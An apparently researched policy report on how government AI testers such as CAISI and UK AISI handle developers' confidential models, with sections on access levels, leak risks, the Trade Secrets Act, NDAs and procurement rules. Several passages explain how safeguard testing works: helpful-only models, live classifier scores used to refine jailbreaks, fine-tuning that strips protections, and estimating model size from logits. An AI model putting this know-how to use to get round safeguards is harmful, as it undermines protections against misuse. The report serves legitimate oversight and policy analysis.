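# How government AI testing bodies protect developers' confidential models and data

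## What developers share with government testers, and what they could lose

An AI company may let a government team test a new model before releasing it. The testers look for abilities that bear on national security, such as finding security flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon, and try to break the safeguards meant to keep customers from using those abilities. In the United States and Britain, developers take part voluntarily. They often show the testers things they show almost nobody else, so the arrangement depends on the testers keeping secrets.

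A 2025 test of two OpenAI products gives an idea of what developers share with government testers. In May 2025, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which were both unreleased. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the testers "helpful-only" versions of its models, with certain guardrails removed, along with unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the monitor models that watch for dangerous requests, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans abusive accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities and described them in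 detailed reports.

OpenAI points out that real attackers would have had none of this help, which let the testers find failures that an outsider would have struggled to find. Anyone who obtained the testers' material would have the same advantage.

### The testing bodies

The American counterpart of UK AISI is a small center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of an executive order by President Trump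 that renames AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, describes NASA's rush to comply with that order. Documents from before that autumn use the older names.

The body's mandate changed along with its names. The Safety Institute was meant to promote safe and trustworthy AI. Under Lutnick, its job became to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping the systems secure, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now describes it as industry's main point of contact in government, with a role that includes signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's,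 and it has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Even so, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which gives that count, adds that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

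In June 2026 the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, became responsible under Executive Order 14409 (2026) for deciding which models have hacking skills strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to all the models on the market. This could require very different things of developers because "access", as Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) observed, could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a version of it inside a government environment, or testing the security of classified networks.

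### Levels of access, and the cost of a leak

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three bands. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal numbers, or the ability to retrain it on custom data. White-box access gives the tester a full view of the internals. A finer division helps when assessing the risk of leaks, because two kinds of access in the same band can carry quite different risks.

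With the shallowest access, a tester gets an account on the developer's interface and sends prompts to the model, which stays on the developer's computers. A tester who leaked information could reveal that the model exists, roughly how good it is and when it will be released. Rivals would be interested in this before the release but not much afterwards. A leak would do the public little harm unless it included a working jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) that the developer hadn't fixed yet. Testers also learn the least from this kind of access. Charnock and colleagues note that no amount of sampling can efficiently cover the range of possible inputs.

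Giving testers a model without safeguards is riskier, even through the same interface. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous prompts and answers. A helpful-only version lacks the refusals, and a developer can turn the classifiers off for one account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models mentions outside evaluators who tested versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. A rival would learn little from a model without safeguards. The danger is to the public, since a dishonest tester or a thief with the tester's password could get help with a cyberattack. The developer can stop the misuse by closing the account but can't take back help the model has already given.

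Testers may also see reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and the scores that classifiers assign to each message. When an attack fails, an ordinary user sees a refusal and has to guess why, but a tester who can see that one wording scored 0.9 for danger and the next scored 0.6 knows that the change brought the attack closer to working. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both governments' testers direct access to classifier scores, which let them refine their attacks. A criminal could use live scores the same way. An old log of scores would probably help less, because nobody can try new wordings against it. Reasoning traces also pose a commercial risk to the developer, since a rival could train its own model to imitate them.

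Internal safety documents range from a list of safeguards to full reports on internal tests. Anthropic gave government testers details of its safeguard architecture, its documented vulnerabilities and the specific requests that its policy prohibits. Charnock and colleagues also include descriptions of the training data, which carry the largest commercial risk because competitors could copy a company's methods for choosing and cleaning data. The documents that could most harm the public if leaked are probably transcripts of internal tests, which might contain information about particular pathogens, and sets of prompts that have beaten the safeguards before. A developer can sometimes answer a question without releasing the document. OpenAI, for example, attested to METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results.

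Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples that the tester picks. Testers use it to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses, which gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do. The developer can offer fine-tuning through its interface and keep the resulting model on its own servers, but the custom dataset and the techniques that got round the protections can still leak. These could remain useful after the test, because some developers sell fine-tuning to customers (for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service), and a method that strips the safeguards from a test version might also work on the models those customers can fine-tune.

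Inspection of internals covers several kinds of number. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. Activations are the values inside the network as it processes a prompt, and gradients show how the output would change if the weights changed slightly. Even logits, the least intimate of these, give away something about the design. The last step of a typical language model computes

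$$z = Wx$$

where $x$ is a list of $h$ internal numbers, $W$ is a fixed matrix and $z$ is the list of logits, one for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Because $W$ never changes, every list of logits lies in a space of at most $h$ dimensions, however many prompts the tester tries. Someone who collects more than $h$ full lists can work out how many of them are independent, and that number is normally $h$, the width of the model. A competitor could use it to estimate the model's size and what it costs to run. Activations and gradients reveal more, and Charnock and colleagues warn that they might let a tester reconstruct some of the model's parameters, or in the extreme its weights. The developer can lower this risk by serving the numbers through an interface or by having the testers work on its premises.

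The deepest level of access is a copy of the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. At every other level, the developer keeps some control after something goes wrong. It can cancel a password, repair a safeguard or retrain a classifier so that a leaked document is out of date. None of these steps affects a copy of the weights. Its holder can train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer receives no log of how the copy is used. The developer may not notice the theft, because the original stays in place. A court can order a known holder to delete the file, but it cannot find copies the holder has already passed on. The developer loses exclusive control of a product that was very expensive to make, and the public is exposed to whatever the model can do without its safeguards,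 until better models make it obsolete.

### Which of these things are trade secrets

Under US federal law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Model weights clearly fit this definition. Details of a model's architecture and a company's methods for selecting training data usually do too. The design of a safeguard probably qualifies if the company keeps it secret. A list of known vulnerabilities is a less clear case, because its value to the company lies mostly in avoiding the harm that would follow if attackers read it.

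Confidential business information is a wider class that covers commercial or financial information, including trade secrets, that a company gives to a government in confidence. A launch date belongs in this class, and the list of vulnerabilities would too, even if a court ruled that it was not a trade secret. Content policies that the company has already published belong in neither class. Transcripts of a government test are hard to classify because the tester wrote half of each one.

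Because an owner must take reasonable measures to keep a secret, a developer that gave testers access without any promise of secrecy would weaken its own claim, since the testers would be free to repeat what they learned. Both definitions also concern only the owner's commercial interest, not danger to others. The password to a helpful-only model, for example, may be worth little to a competitor but still be very dangerous if leaked.

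Some of the secrecy is legitimate. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for much deeper outside scrutiny of AI companies than exists now, but they accept that many details relevant to safety should stay confidential. They note that companies routinely give financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers access to sensitive files under controlled terms.

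Testers also have secrets to protect. A good test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon may contain hazardous questions, and any test loses its value if the developer can train the model on the questions. The NSA's cyber benchmark under the June order is classified. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complaining that developers can neither see nor contest it. If a government team types secret questions into a company's interface, the company's logs may record them. One possible solution is to use hardware enclaves, protected areas of a processor that keep data encrypted even from the machine's operator.

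### The people who run the tests

Both federal employees and contractor staff can take part in a government test. Federal employees are civil servants and other officers or employees of an agency, which may not be the agency that signed the agreement with the developer. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests. Contractor staff do the agency's work, sometimes alongside its employees, but a company, university or nonprofit employs them, and the agency controls their work through a contract.

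A university or other outside employer lends assigned staff to the agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which treats them as federal employees for some purposes. They normally return to that employer when the assignment ends.

A contractor runs a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for a sponsoring agency on a long-term basis. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is one, as are most of the Energy Department's national laboratories. Anthropic has thanked staff at the national laboratories for their part in its work on nuclear safeguards for AI. Procurement rules give FFRDCs more access to sensitive government and supplier data than contractors normally get, but FFRDC staff are still the contractor's employees.

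All of these people can change jobs and take what they remember with them. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who review several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. People also move between developers and agencies. In spring 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became director of CAISSI and, Axios reported, held the job for four days.

A developer that shares voluntarily can stop at any level of access, and how much it shares may depend on who is asking. Do developers show more to federal employees or to contractor staff, and do they have good reason to trust either group with more?

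## The Trade Secrets Act and the people it binds

Under the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code, a federal employee who leaks a company's secrets can go to prison. The Act doesn't apply to most contractor staff, so it is the obvious candidate if developers have a legal reason to trust employees with more than contractors. Its text is in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*. Congress assembled it from three older statutes in 1948 and last amended it in 2008.

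### Who and what the Act covers

The Act applies to four groups. Officers and employees of the United States and its departments and agencies are by far the largest. The others are people acting on behalf of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, certain Justice Department agents who work on antitrust investigations, and private-sector employees assigned to an agency under the exchange program in chapter 37 of title 5.

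Ordinary contractor staff aren't on the list, though a prosecutor could argue that anyone who does government work in a government office is an "employee", whoever pays the salary. The rest of the list makes that reading hard to believe. Congress added the three smaller groups one at a time, in 1980, 1992 and 2002, and would have had little reason to do so if "employee" already covered outsiders who work for the government. The Act's phrase for the housing agency, "any person acting on behalf of", is broad enough to include a contractor, but the Act has no such phrase for other agencies. The next section of the code, on bank examination reports, applies to examiners "public or private".

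The list of protected information is much broader. It includes trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work and apparatus, along with a person's or company's identity, income, profits, losses and spending. The employee must have learned the information through official work, or through an investigation, report or filing. Almost everything a developer shows to a government tester would fall into one of these categories. Weights are a trade secret, and a launch date concerns the company's operations. A list of unfixed vulnerabilities and the password to a helpful-only model are probably covered too, whether or not a competitor would pay for them. The government's own test questions are less likely to qualify, because they aren't information about a company.

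Read literally, the list is so broad that a civil servant could commit a crime by mentioning a supplier's name. A federal appeals court faced this problem in the case of Wallace Wallington, a Customs Service employee. In July 1986 an old friend asked him to check on several people she thought were dealing drugs. Wallington had their details run through a confidential law enforcement database. According to the government's evidence, he then told her the results, which included arrest and conviction records. A jury convicted him under the Act, and he appealed, arguing that it was unconstitutionally broad and vague.

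Judge Garwood (1989), in *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Wallace G. Wallington, Defendant-appellant*, upheld the conviction by reading the Act more narrowly. On this reading, information is confidential only if a statute, a regulation or a lawful official policy of the agency forbids its release, and the employee must know that it does. Garwood relied partly on the old principle that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The same principle would help a contractor whom a prosecutor tried to treat as an employee.

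Garwood's court covers only Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so its ruling doesn't bind judges in Maryland, where NIST has its headquarters. Federal prosecutors have adopted the test anyway. The Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived section of its guidance, lists what they have to prove:

- the defendant was an officer or employee of the United States;
- the defendant disclosed confidential information;
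- the defendant knew that agency policy, a regulation or a law forbade the disclosure.

Developers have a reason to care about CAISI's written policies. If a clear policy says that nobody may release a developer's material, and all staff have read it, a prosecutor can fairly easily show that a leaker knew the release was forbidden. If the policy is vague, the leaker can plausibly claim not to have known.

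The knowledge requirement also means that the Act doesn't punish carelessness. A tester who leaves a laptop on a train hasn't knowingly disclosed anything, and neither has an agency whose poor security lets hackers take a developer's files. The agency can still discipline the people responsible. For instance, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding of business information penalty for wrongful disclosure* makes failure to safeguard business information a ground for dismissal at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

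### What counts as an unlawful disclosure

An employee breaks the Act by publishing or divulging protected information, or making it known "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". Telling one friend was enough in Wallington's case. A tester who told a reporter that a new model was coming out in March could commit the same offense as one who posted its weights online, although a judge would presumably sentence them differently.

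Authorization can come from a statute or, as Cohen explains in *Federal issues in trade secret law*, from an agency's regulations if Congress gave the agency the power to make them. The Supreme Court considered the limits of that power in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), a dispute about public records. The Justice Department notes in its guidance that the decision left people confused about when releasing a record could be a crime. It directs prosecutors not to use the Act against an official who released a document while trying in good faith to comply with the Freedom of Information Act.

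A CAISI employee can give a developer's documents to a contractor helping with the test if some law permits it. If no law does, the employee may have committed a crime by handing them over. Either way, the Act doesn't apply to what the contractor does with the documents afterwards, so lawful disclosures may matter to a developer as much as unlawful ones.

The law may also leave room for whistleblowers. Garwood accepted that in "an extraordinary case" an employee's interest in speaking about a matter of vital public concern might outweigh the government's interest in secrecy. He didn't have to decide which cases would qualify, because Wallington hadn't spoken out about any such matter. A CAISSI tester who went public with evidence that a company was about to release a very dangerous model could try this defense, but relying on it would be risky.

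The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine. The fine was capped at $1,000 until 1996, when the general federal limits began to apply. For a misdemeanor of this grade, those limits allow a fine of up to $100,000, or twice what the offender gained or the victim lost if that is more. A convicted employee must also be fired. Wallington received a $250 fine and two years of probation.

### Using a secret without telling anyone

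Every verb in the Act describes passing information on. Suppose a CAISSI tester learns how a developer filters its training data and uses the method in his own start-up. If he tells nobody where the method came from or how it works, the Act probably doesn't apply. It is hard to use a secret like this for long without telling someone, because he would need colleagues to help build the product. But a tester who knows about an unannounced launch could make money by trading shares without telling anyone what he knows.

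The gap seems to come from the Act's age and purpose rather than from a rule Congress follows everywhere. For example, under the pesticide law in the Agriculture title of the U.S. Code, anyone who, with intent to defraud, "uses or reveals" a product formula obtained under that law faces up to three years in prison.

Other rules overlap with the Trade Secrets Act. Federal ethics rules forbid employees to use nonpublic information for private gain, though breaking them usually leads to discipline rather than prison. The general law against stealing trade secrets carries a heavier penalty, up to ten years in prison. This law, the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets*, applies to "whoever" converts a trade secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, intending or knowing that this will injure the owner. Congress enacted it in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Before then,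 according to the Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section, no federal statute explicitly made the theft of commercial trade secrets a crime, and the Trade Secrets Act was one of the few laws that could punish it in limited situations.

Because this law applies to everyone, it removes much of the difference between employees and contractor staff in the cases developers fear most. A contractor who sold a copy of the weights to a rival would face the same penalties as a civil servant who did so, and those penalties are far heavier than any under the Trade Secrets Act. The difference remains when the leaker has no economic motive. If a contractor tells a journalist about a model's weaknesses out of alarm, or tells a friend out of interest, it is hard to prove that they intended to benefit anyone economically. The information may not even be a trade secret. A federal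 employee who did the same could still be prosecuted under the Trade Secrets Act.

The Justice Department's guidance also mentions laws against stealing government property and disclosing national defense information. Those laws aren't limited to employees either. They would matter more in classified tests, such as the NSA's, than in CAISI's unclassified work, where the information belongs to a company.

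### Who counts as an employee

The Trade Secrets Act clearly covers civil servants at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. It also covers civil servants whom other agencies send to help with a test, because it applies to employees of any federal department.

The Act also applies to company employees on exchange under chapter 37 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. It covers anyone who "is or was" on such an assignment, so it continues to apply after they return to the company. Title 5 also bars them from access to trade secrets, or any other nonpublic information, of commercial value to their home company. An OpenAI engineer on exchange at CAISI therefore couldn't look at the design of Anthropic's safeguards, and probably couldn't do much testing of rival models.

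This category may include almost no one. Congress created the program in 2002 for information technology staff and originally allowed new assignments for only five years. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, has a similar program. The U.S. Code treats visitors under that program as Defense Department employees for purposes of the Act, and no new assignment under it may begin after December 31, 2026.

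The Trade Secrets Act applies to an FFRDC researcher who comes to CAISI under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, whether the agency appoints her or takes her on detail. Congress wrote the main provision for people on loan from state and local governments, but the U.S. Code's *Assignments to and from States* extends the same treatment to staff of universities and "other organizations", a category that includes FFRDCs. A temporary appointment makes the researcher a federal employee for nearly all purposes other than retirement, life insurance and health benefits. If she comes "on detail", her home employer usually still pays her. The U.S. Code's *Assignments of Employees From State or Local Governments*, as it stood in September 2026, treats a person on detail as a federal employee only for certain listed purposes, but these include section 1905, the Trade Secrets Act.

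The Trade Secrets Act may stop applying to someone detailed to an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act when she returns to her home employer. The clause on details applies "during the period of assignment" and has no equivalent of the words "is or was", which extend the Trade Secrets Act to former participants in the company exchange program. The provisions on details also lack the exchange program's rule against seeing secrets that would be valuable to the home employer. The federal criminal law on conflicts of interest does apply to her during the detail.

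If the same researcher instead does the same test at the same desk under the FFRDC's contract with the agency, the Trade Secrets Act no longer applies to her, because she isn't a federal employee and no statute treats her as one. Her obligations come from the contract, any NDA she has signed, and laws that apply to everyone, such as the one on trade secret theft. A developer couldn't tell the difference by watching her work, so if it cares about the Act, it has to ask what arrangement each tester is working under.

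The Act's coverage of an unpaid guest researcher depends on whether the guest has an appointment or comes under a statute that treats guests as employees. Lack of pay doesn't settle the question, because someone on detail may receive nothing from the agency and still fall under the Act, and the government can formally appoint people who work for free. A visiting academic who has only signed an agreement to use NIST's facilities probably has neither an appointment nor statutory coverage, and so could see a good deal of confidential material without risking a penalty under the Act.

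Companies may worry most about a former government employee who now works for a rival developer. The Act applies to whoever, "being" an officer or employee, discloses protected information, which suggests that it covers only current staff. Congress usually makes it clear when it wants to cover people who have left. The census secrecy law, *Wrongful disclosure of information*, applies to a person "being or having been" on the staff, and the U.S. Code provision on information gathered under the chemical weapons treaty also covers former officers and employees. The Act also requires removal from office, which makes little sense as a penalty for someone who has already resigned.

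A prosecutor could reply that the Act covers anyone who was an employee when he learned the secret, since it refers to information that came to him "in the course of his employment". That reading is arguable, but a court would have to stretch the wording against the defendant to accept it. A tester who resigns on Friday and describes a developer's safeguards to new colleagues at a competitor on Monday probably does not violate the Trade Secrets Act. The main criminal risk to the tester would then be the law on trade secret theft, which would require prosecutors to show that the tester meant to benefit the new employer and harm the developer.

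### Laws that do cover contractors

Congress has closed the contractor gap in several other fields where companies must give the government valuable data, most directly in the pesticide law. That law lets the EPA share a manufacturer's confidential information with a contractor who needs it to do the work properly, but the EPA must require the contractor to take security precautions. The contractor and its staff then count as federal employees under the law's own secrecy offense, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information*. The offense carries up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, and it also covers former employees. It replaces the Trade Secrets Act for information obtained under the pesticide law.

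The Toxic Substances Control Act, which regulates industrial chemicals, takes a simpler approach. Its secrecy offense used to cover current and former federal officers and employees, but Congress rewrote it in 2016. Under the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* title, it now applies to any individual who has access to protected information and willfully discloses it to someone not entitled to receive it, knowing that it is protected. It doesn't matter whether the leaker was an employee, a contractor or a guest. The maximum prison term is again one year.

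In 1980, Congress added a second offense alongside the Trade Secrets Act for hazardous waste information. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* makes it a crime for "any person not subject to" section 1905, the Trade Secrets Act, to knowingly and willfully disclose the same information, with a maximum of a year in prison and a $5,000 fine. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the EPA to warn contractors about the penalties when it gives them such information. The extra offense is good evidence that the Trade Secrets Act does not apply to everyone who handles companies' data for the government, since it would otherwise be pointless.

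Tax secrecy law is much stricter than the Trade Secrets Act. One of the statutes that Congress merged into the Act in 1948 had applied to "any person" who published income tax data, but the drafters dropped that part because the tax code already covered it. According to the Department of Justice's *IRS Consultant Charged with Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations*, Charles Littlejohn was working at the Internal Revenue Service as a government contractor when he stole the tax information of a senior official and thousands of the country's wealthiest people and gave it to two news organizations. In 2023, prosecutors charged him with a single count that carried up to five years in prison, and the judge gave him the maximum, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Under the Trade Secrets Act alone, he would have had a good defense because he was a contractor, and even an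 employee would have faced no more than one year on a single count.

None of these laws specifically covers AI models. If Congress wanted one that did, the chemical law would be the best to copy because it applies to people based on their access rather than their job title. The same wording would cover FFRDC researchers working under contract, guest academics and former civil servants. Some outside experts might hesitate to help with a test if a mistake could send them to prison, though a law limited to knowing and willful disclosures shouldn't deter them much. The law would also need to prohibit people from misusing a secret even if they don't disclose it.

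### A crime that prosecutors seldom charge

Prosecutors hardly ever use the Trade Secrets Act. In 1989 Garwood called convictions "very rare" and knew of only one earlier reported court opinion about one, from 1969. Prosecutions still seem rare. As of August 2026, the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse at Syracuse University, which tracks federal enforcement, listed two under the Act for the fiscal year that began in October 2025. That count covers every federal agency and every type of information in the Act, so the two cases may not have involved companies' secrets.

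The Act comes up more often in civil disputes than in criminal prosecutions. The legal database Counsel Stack lists 20 cases related to the Act's section of the U.S. Code. Judging by their names, most are disputes between companies or individuals and government bodies, or between private parties. Only one, *United States v. Valdes*, is a criminal prosecution, and the charge was accepting illegal gratuities.

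Prosecutors use the law against trade secret theft only a little more often. The clearinghouse counted six prosecutions and three convictions under it in fiscal year 2026. Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, an older review, found about 124 prosecutions under the entire Economic Espionage Act.

Two prosecutions in most of a year, from a federal civilian workforce of roughly two million, could mean that federal employees are very good at keeping companies' secrets. It could also mean that leaks rarely come to light, that agencies respond by firing people, or that prosecutors see little point in bringing a misdemeanor case when a more serious charge is available. We can't tell which from the figures, but they do show that a leaker who considers the odds has little reason to expect prosecution.

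The likely sentence is also small compared with what an AI company's secrets are worth. A tester who took a developer's training methods to a rival might get a job that paid several times a government salary. Wallington's $250 fine and probation would be trivial by comparison, and even a few months in prison might not deter someone who thought the chance of getting caught was one in a hundred. The Economic Espionage Act's ten-year maximum, which applies to both employees and contractor staff, is probably a stronger deterrent to deliberate theft of this kind.

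The Trade Secrets Act probably has more effect on people who aren't calculating at all. Most civil servants don't want a criminal record, and many will keep quiet about a launch date because they know that talking about it is a crime. The Act also gives employees a good answer to anyone who presses them for information. Cohen notes that a civil servant can even cite it in court as a reason not to reveal a secret, until the judge overrules the objection. Garwood saw a benefit for the government too, since people are less willing to cooperate with it if they fear that their trade secrets will leak. The same applies to AI developers who take part in tests voluntarily.

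Job loss is probably the penalty that most employees would fear, but the Act adds less to that threat than it seems to, because an agency can dismiss a leaker without a conviction and a contractor can dismiss its own staff too. The threat is also weakest for the testers whom AI companies most want to hire, because they could leave for a better-paid job and would probably then be outside the Act.

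## Nondisclosure agreements and procurement rules for contractor staff

When a contractor's employee tests a model, the duty to keep the developer's secrets comes mainly from promises, usually three. The agency promises the developer to keep the material confidential. The contractor promises the agency, in its contract, to protect what it receives. The employee makes the same promise to the contractor by signing a personal NDA. Sometimes the developer also signs an NDA directly with the contractor or with each tester.

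A confidentiality promise normally binds only the person who made it. If the agency leaves a clause out of its contract, or the contractor forgets to collect a tester's signature, that tester may have little obligation to the developer, and the developer may not find out until something leaks.

### Who can enforce each promise

If a contractor's tester tells a friend at a rival company how a developer's classifiers work, the contractor can fire her and sue her under her NDA. The agency can end the contract, claim damages from the contractor or decline to hire it again. The developer can complain to the agency, and may have a claim against the government if the agency broke its own promise. Under ordinary contract law, the developer can sue the tester or the contractor for breach of contract only if one of them promised it something or if the parties to one of the contracts meant to give it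 the right to sue, making it a "third-party beneficiary".

A leak hurts the developer most, but the developer may have the weakest contractual rights, and the contractor and the agency have less reason to enforce theirs. A contractor that sues its own employee draws attention to its own failure. An agency with a small budget and few qualified testers may not want to lose a contractor over one person's indiscretion.

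Trade secret law lets an owner sue without a contract, but the owner has to show that the information was a trade secret, which could be hard for a launch date or a list of vulnerabilities. A direct NDA avoids that problem because it can specify what the contractor must protect.

Signed agreements may still leave gaps. The agency's contract might protect "government information", and a court would then have to decide whether that includes a company's files. The contractor might use a subcontractor whose staff have signed nothing. A personal NDA might expire after three years, while the model weights are still valuable.

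Another common problem is failing to mark confidential information. Cohen describes *Xerxe Group v. United States* (2002), in which a company sent the government an unsolicited proposal with a confidentiality notice on the cover page but not on each page that contained its data. A federal appeals court agreed that the government owed the company nothing. The case concerned procurement rules on proposals, but an NDA that covers only marked material would cause a similar problem in model testing. Testers learn a great deal from calls with the developer's engineers, which can't be stamped "confidential," and from live classifier scores, so a developer would want the NDA to cover spoken and displayed information too.

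A well-written NDA can close the gaps in the Trade Secrets Act. It can forbid a tester to use a secret in her own work, bind her after she changes jobs, and make the contractor liable for carelessness. On paper, a contractor's employee with a good NDA may therefore have stricter duties to a developer than a civil servant who is subject only to the Act.

Enforcing these promises is harder. No individual could pay for the loss of a leading model's weights, and many nonprofits couldn't either. A court can order a tester to stop disclosing confidential information, but only after the developer or contractor learns that she has begun. Federal procurement rules also forbid contractors from requiring staff to sign confidentiality agreements that would stop them from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to government investigators. A tester who thought a contractor was faking its results could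 therefore report this to an inspector general, regardless of her NDA.

### What the procurement rules require

Most federal agencies buy goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government is rewriting. In 2025, agencies began using new versions of its parts under temporary permissions to depart from the official text. In June 2026, OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first of three batches of proposed rules that would make the changes permanent. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, reported that virtually all agencies had adopted the temporary versions. The proposals for Parts 9 and 35, which matter most here, came out on September 18, with comments due by October 19 and no date for final rules. For now, the text agencies use can differ from the official text, sometimes in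 its numbering.

Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* explains that the new version of Part 3 tells contractors to obtain a signed NDA from each "covered employee" and to prohibit the use of nonpublic information for personal gain. The FAR has traditionally defined covered employees as people who help an agency with its purchasing, for example by evaluating bids or managing contracts. That definition leaves out an engineer who checks whether a model can write malware, unless the agency is deciding whether to buy the model. For most tests of unreleased models, the agency would have to write the NDA requirement into its own contract.

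Section 9.505-4 of the FAR is more useful to developers. It belongs to Subpart 9.5, the rules on contractors' conflicts of interest, and applies to contractors that provide "advisory and assistance services" to the government. If such a contractor gains access to another company's proprietary information during the work, it must agree with that company to protect the information for as long as it remains proprietary and to use it only for the purpose for which the company supplied it. The agency's contracting officer must obtain copies of these agreements and check that the parties have properly signed them.

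When the contractor promises the developer confidentiality, the developer can enforce that promise without the agency's help. Testing a model so that officials can judge its risks probably counts as an advisory service, although an agency might classify some contracts differently. The duty of confidentiality falls on the contractor rather than on each employee, so the contractor still needs personal NDAs with its staff.

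The section's protection isn't meant to cover information that a company furnishes voluntarily without limits on its use. Developers furnish their models voluntarily, so they need to state those limits before they hand anything over.

The section seems to have kept its number so far. The codified *Part 9* still listed it in August 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 9 Crosswalk*, which compares the old and new versions, lists no new number for it. But it may move, because the Federal Register (2025) published a proposal that January to move the conflict-of-interest rules to a new subpart, 3.12. According to Schwabe, the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, left that proposal to a separate rulemaking when it revised Part 3.

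Procurement rules may not change quickly. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Organizational Conflicts of Interest* (2011) proposed additional rules on contractors' access to nonpublic information. The agencies withdrew the proposal ten years later, partly because so much time had passed.

### Special access for FFRDCs

A separate rule covers federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The old version, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, gives them access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, "beyond that which is common to the normal contractual relationship". The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) still quoted this wording in May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 35 Crosswalk* shows that in the new version the rule is at 35.402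 and the rules on sponsoring agreements have moved from 35.017-1 to 35.403.

The new text, in the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, uses the simpler phrase "special access" for the same kinds of data. In return for this access, an FFRDC must act in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It must not use its privileged access to compete with the private sector. This is slightly firmer than the old rule, which stated only that the government did not intend such competition.

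The ban on competition is valuable to an AI developer. An FFRDC can't use its access to sell services to the developer's rivals or build a product from what it has learned, as a commercial testing company might want to do. The sponsoring agreement must also bar the FFRDC from competing with other organizations for most federal contracts.

The restriction on competing for contracts doesn't cover the other work of the FFRDC's parent organization, though. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, runs the Software Engineering Institute for the Defense Department and also has a large AI faculty. The institute may not use a developer's files to compete with the private sector, and the university would be wise to keep those files from its other researchers. The FAR rule doesn't specify how to separate the two groups, so the contract has to include those terms.

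The access rule also doesn't mention the owner's consent, require an NDA or explain how an FFRDC should store the data. The Defense Department didn't consider the rule enough to let officials hand over whatever an FFRDC needed. Officials usually wanted the owner's agreement first, to avoid breaking the Trade Secrets Act.

A testing agency might also use an FFRDC that it doesn't sponsor. The new rules allow this if the sponsor permits it, and the sponsoring agreement must state whether the FFRDC can accept outside work. The Defense Department, for example, sponsors MIT Lincoln Laboratory. If CAISSI hired the laboratory, the laboratory's secrecy terms with Defense might not mention CAISSI's developers, so CAISSI would need to add its own terms.

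### Defense Department support contractors

The Defense Department hires many companies to help it manage weapons programs, and they often need to see other firms' designs. The department's procurement rules cover this more thoroughly than the FAR does. They let the department show a supplier's restricted technical data to a "covered government support contractor", a firm hired mainly to give the government independent advice or technical help. The firm can't be affiliated with the program's main contractor or with that contractor's direct competitors.

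The supplier can't veto the access, but the support contractor may use the data only for its work for the government and must notify the supplier that it has access. If the supplier asks for an NDA, the support contractor must sign one with it, but the supplier can't use this NDA to impose extra conditions unless the support contractor agrees. Before its employees see the data, the support contractor must make sure that they have a duty to protect it.

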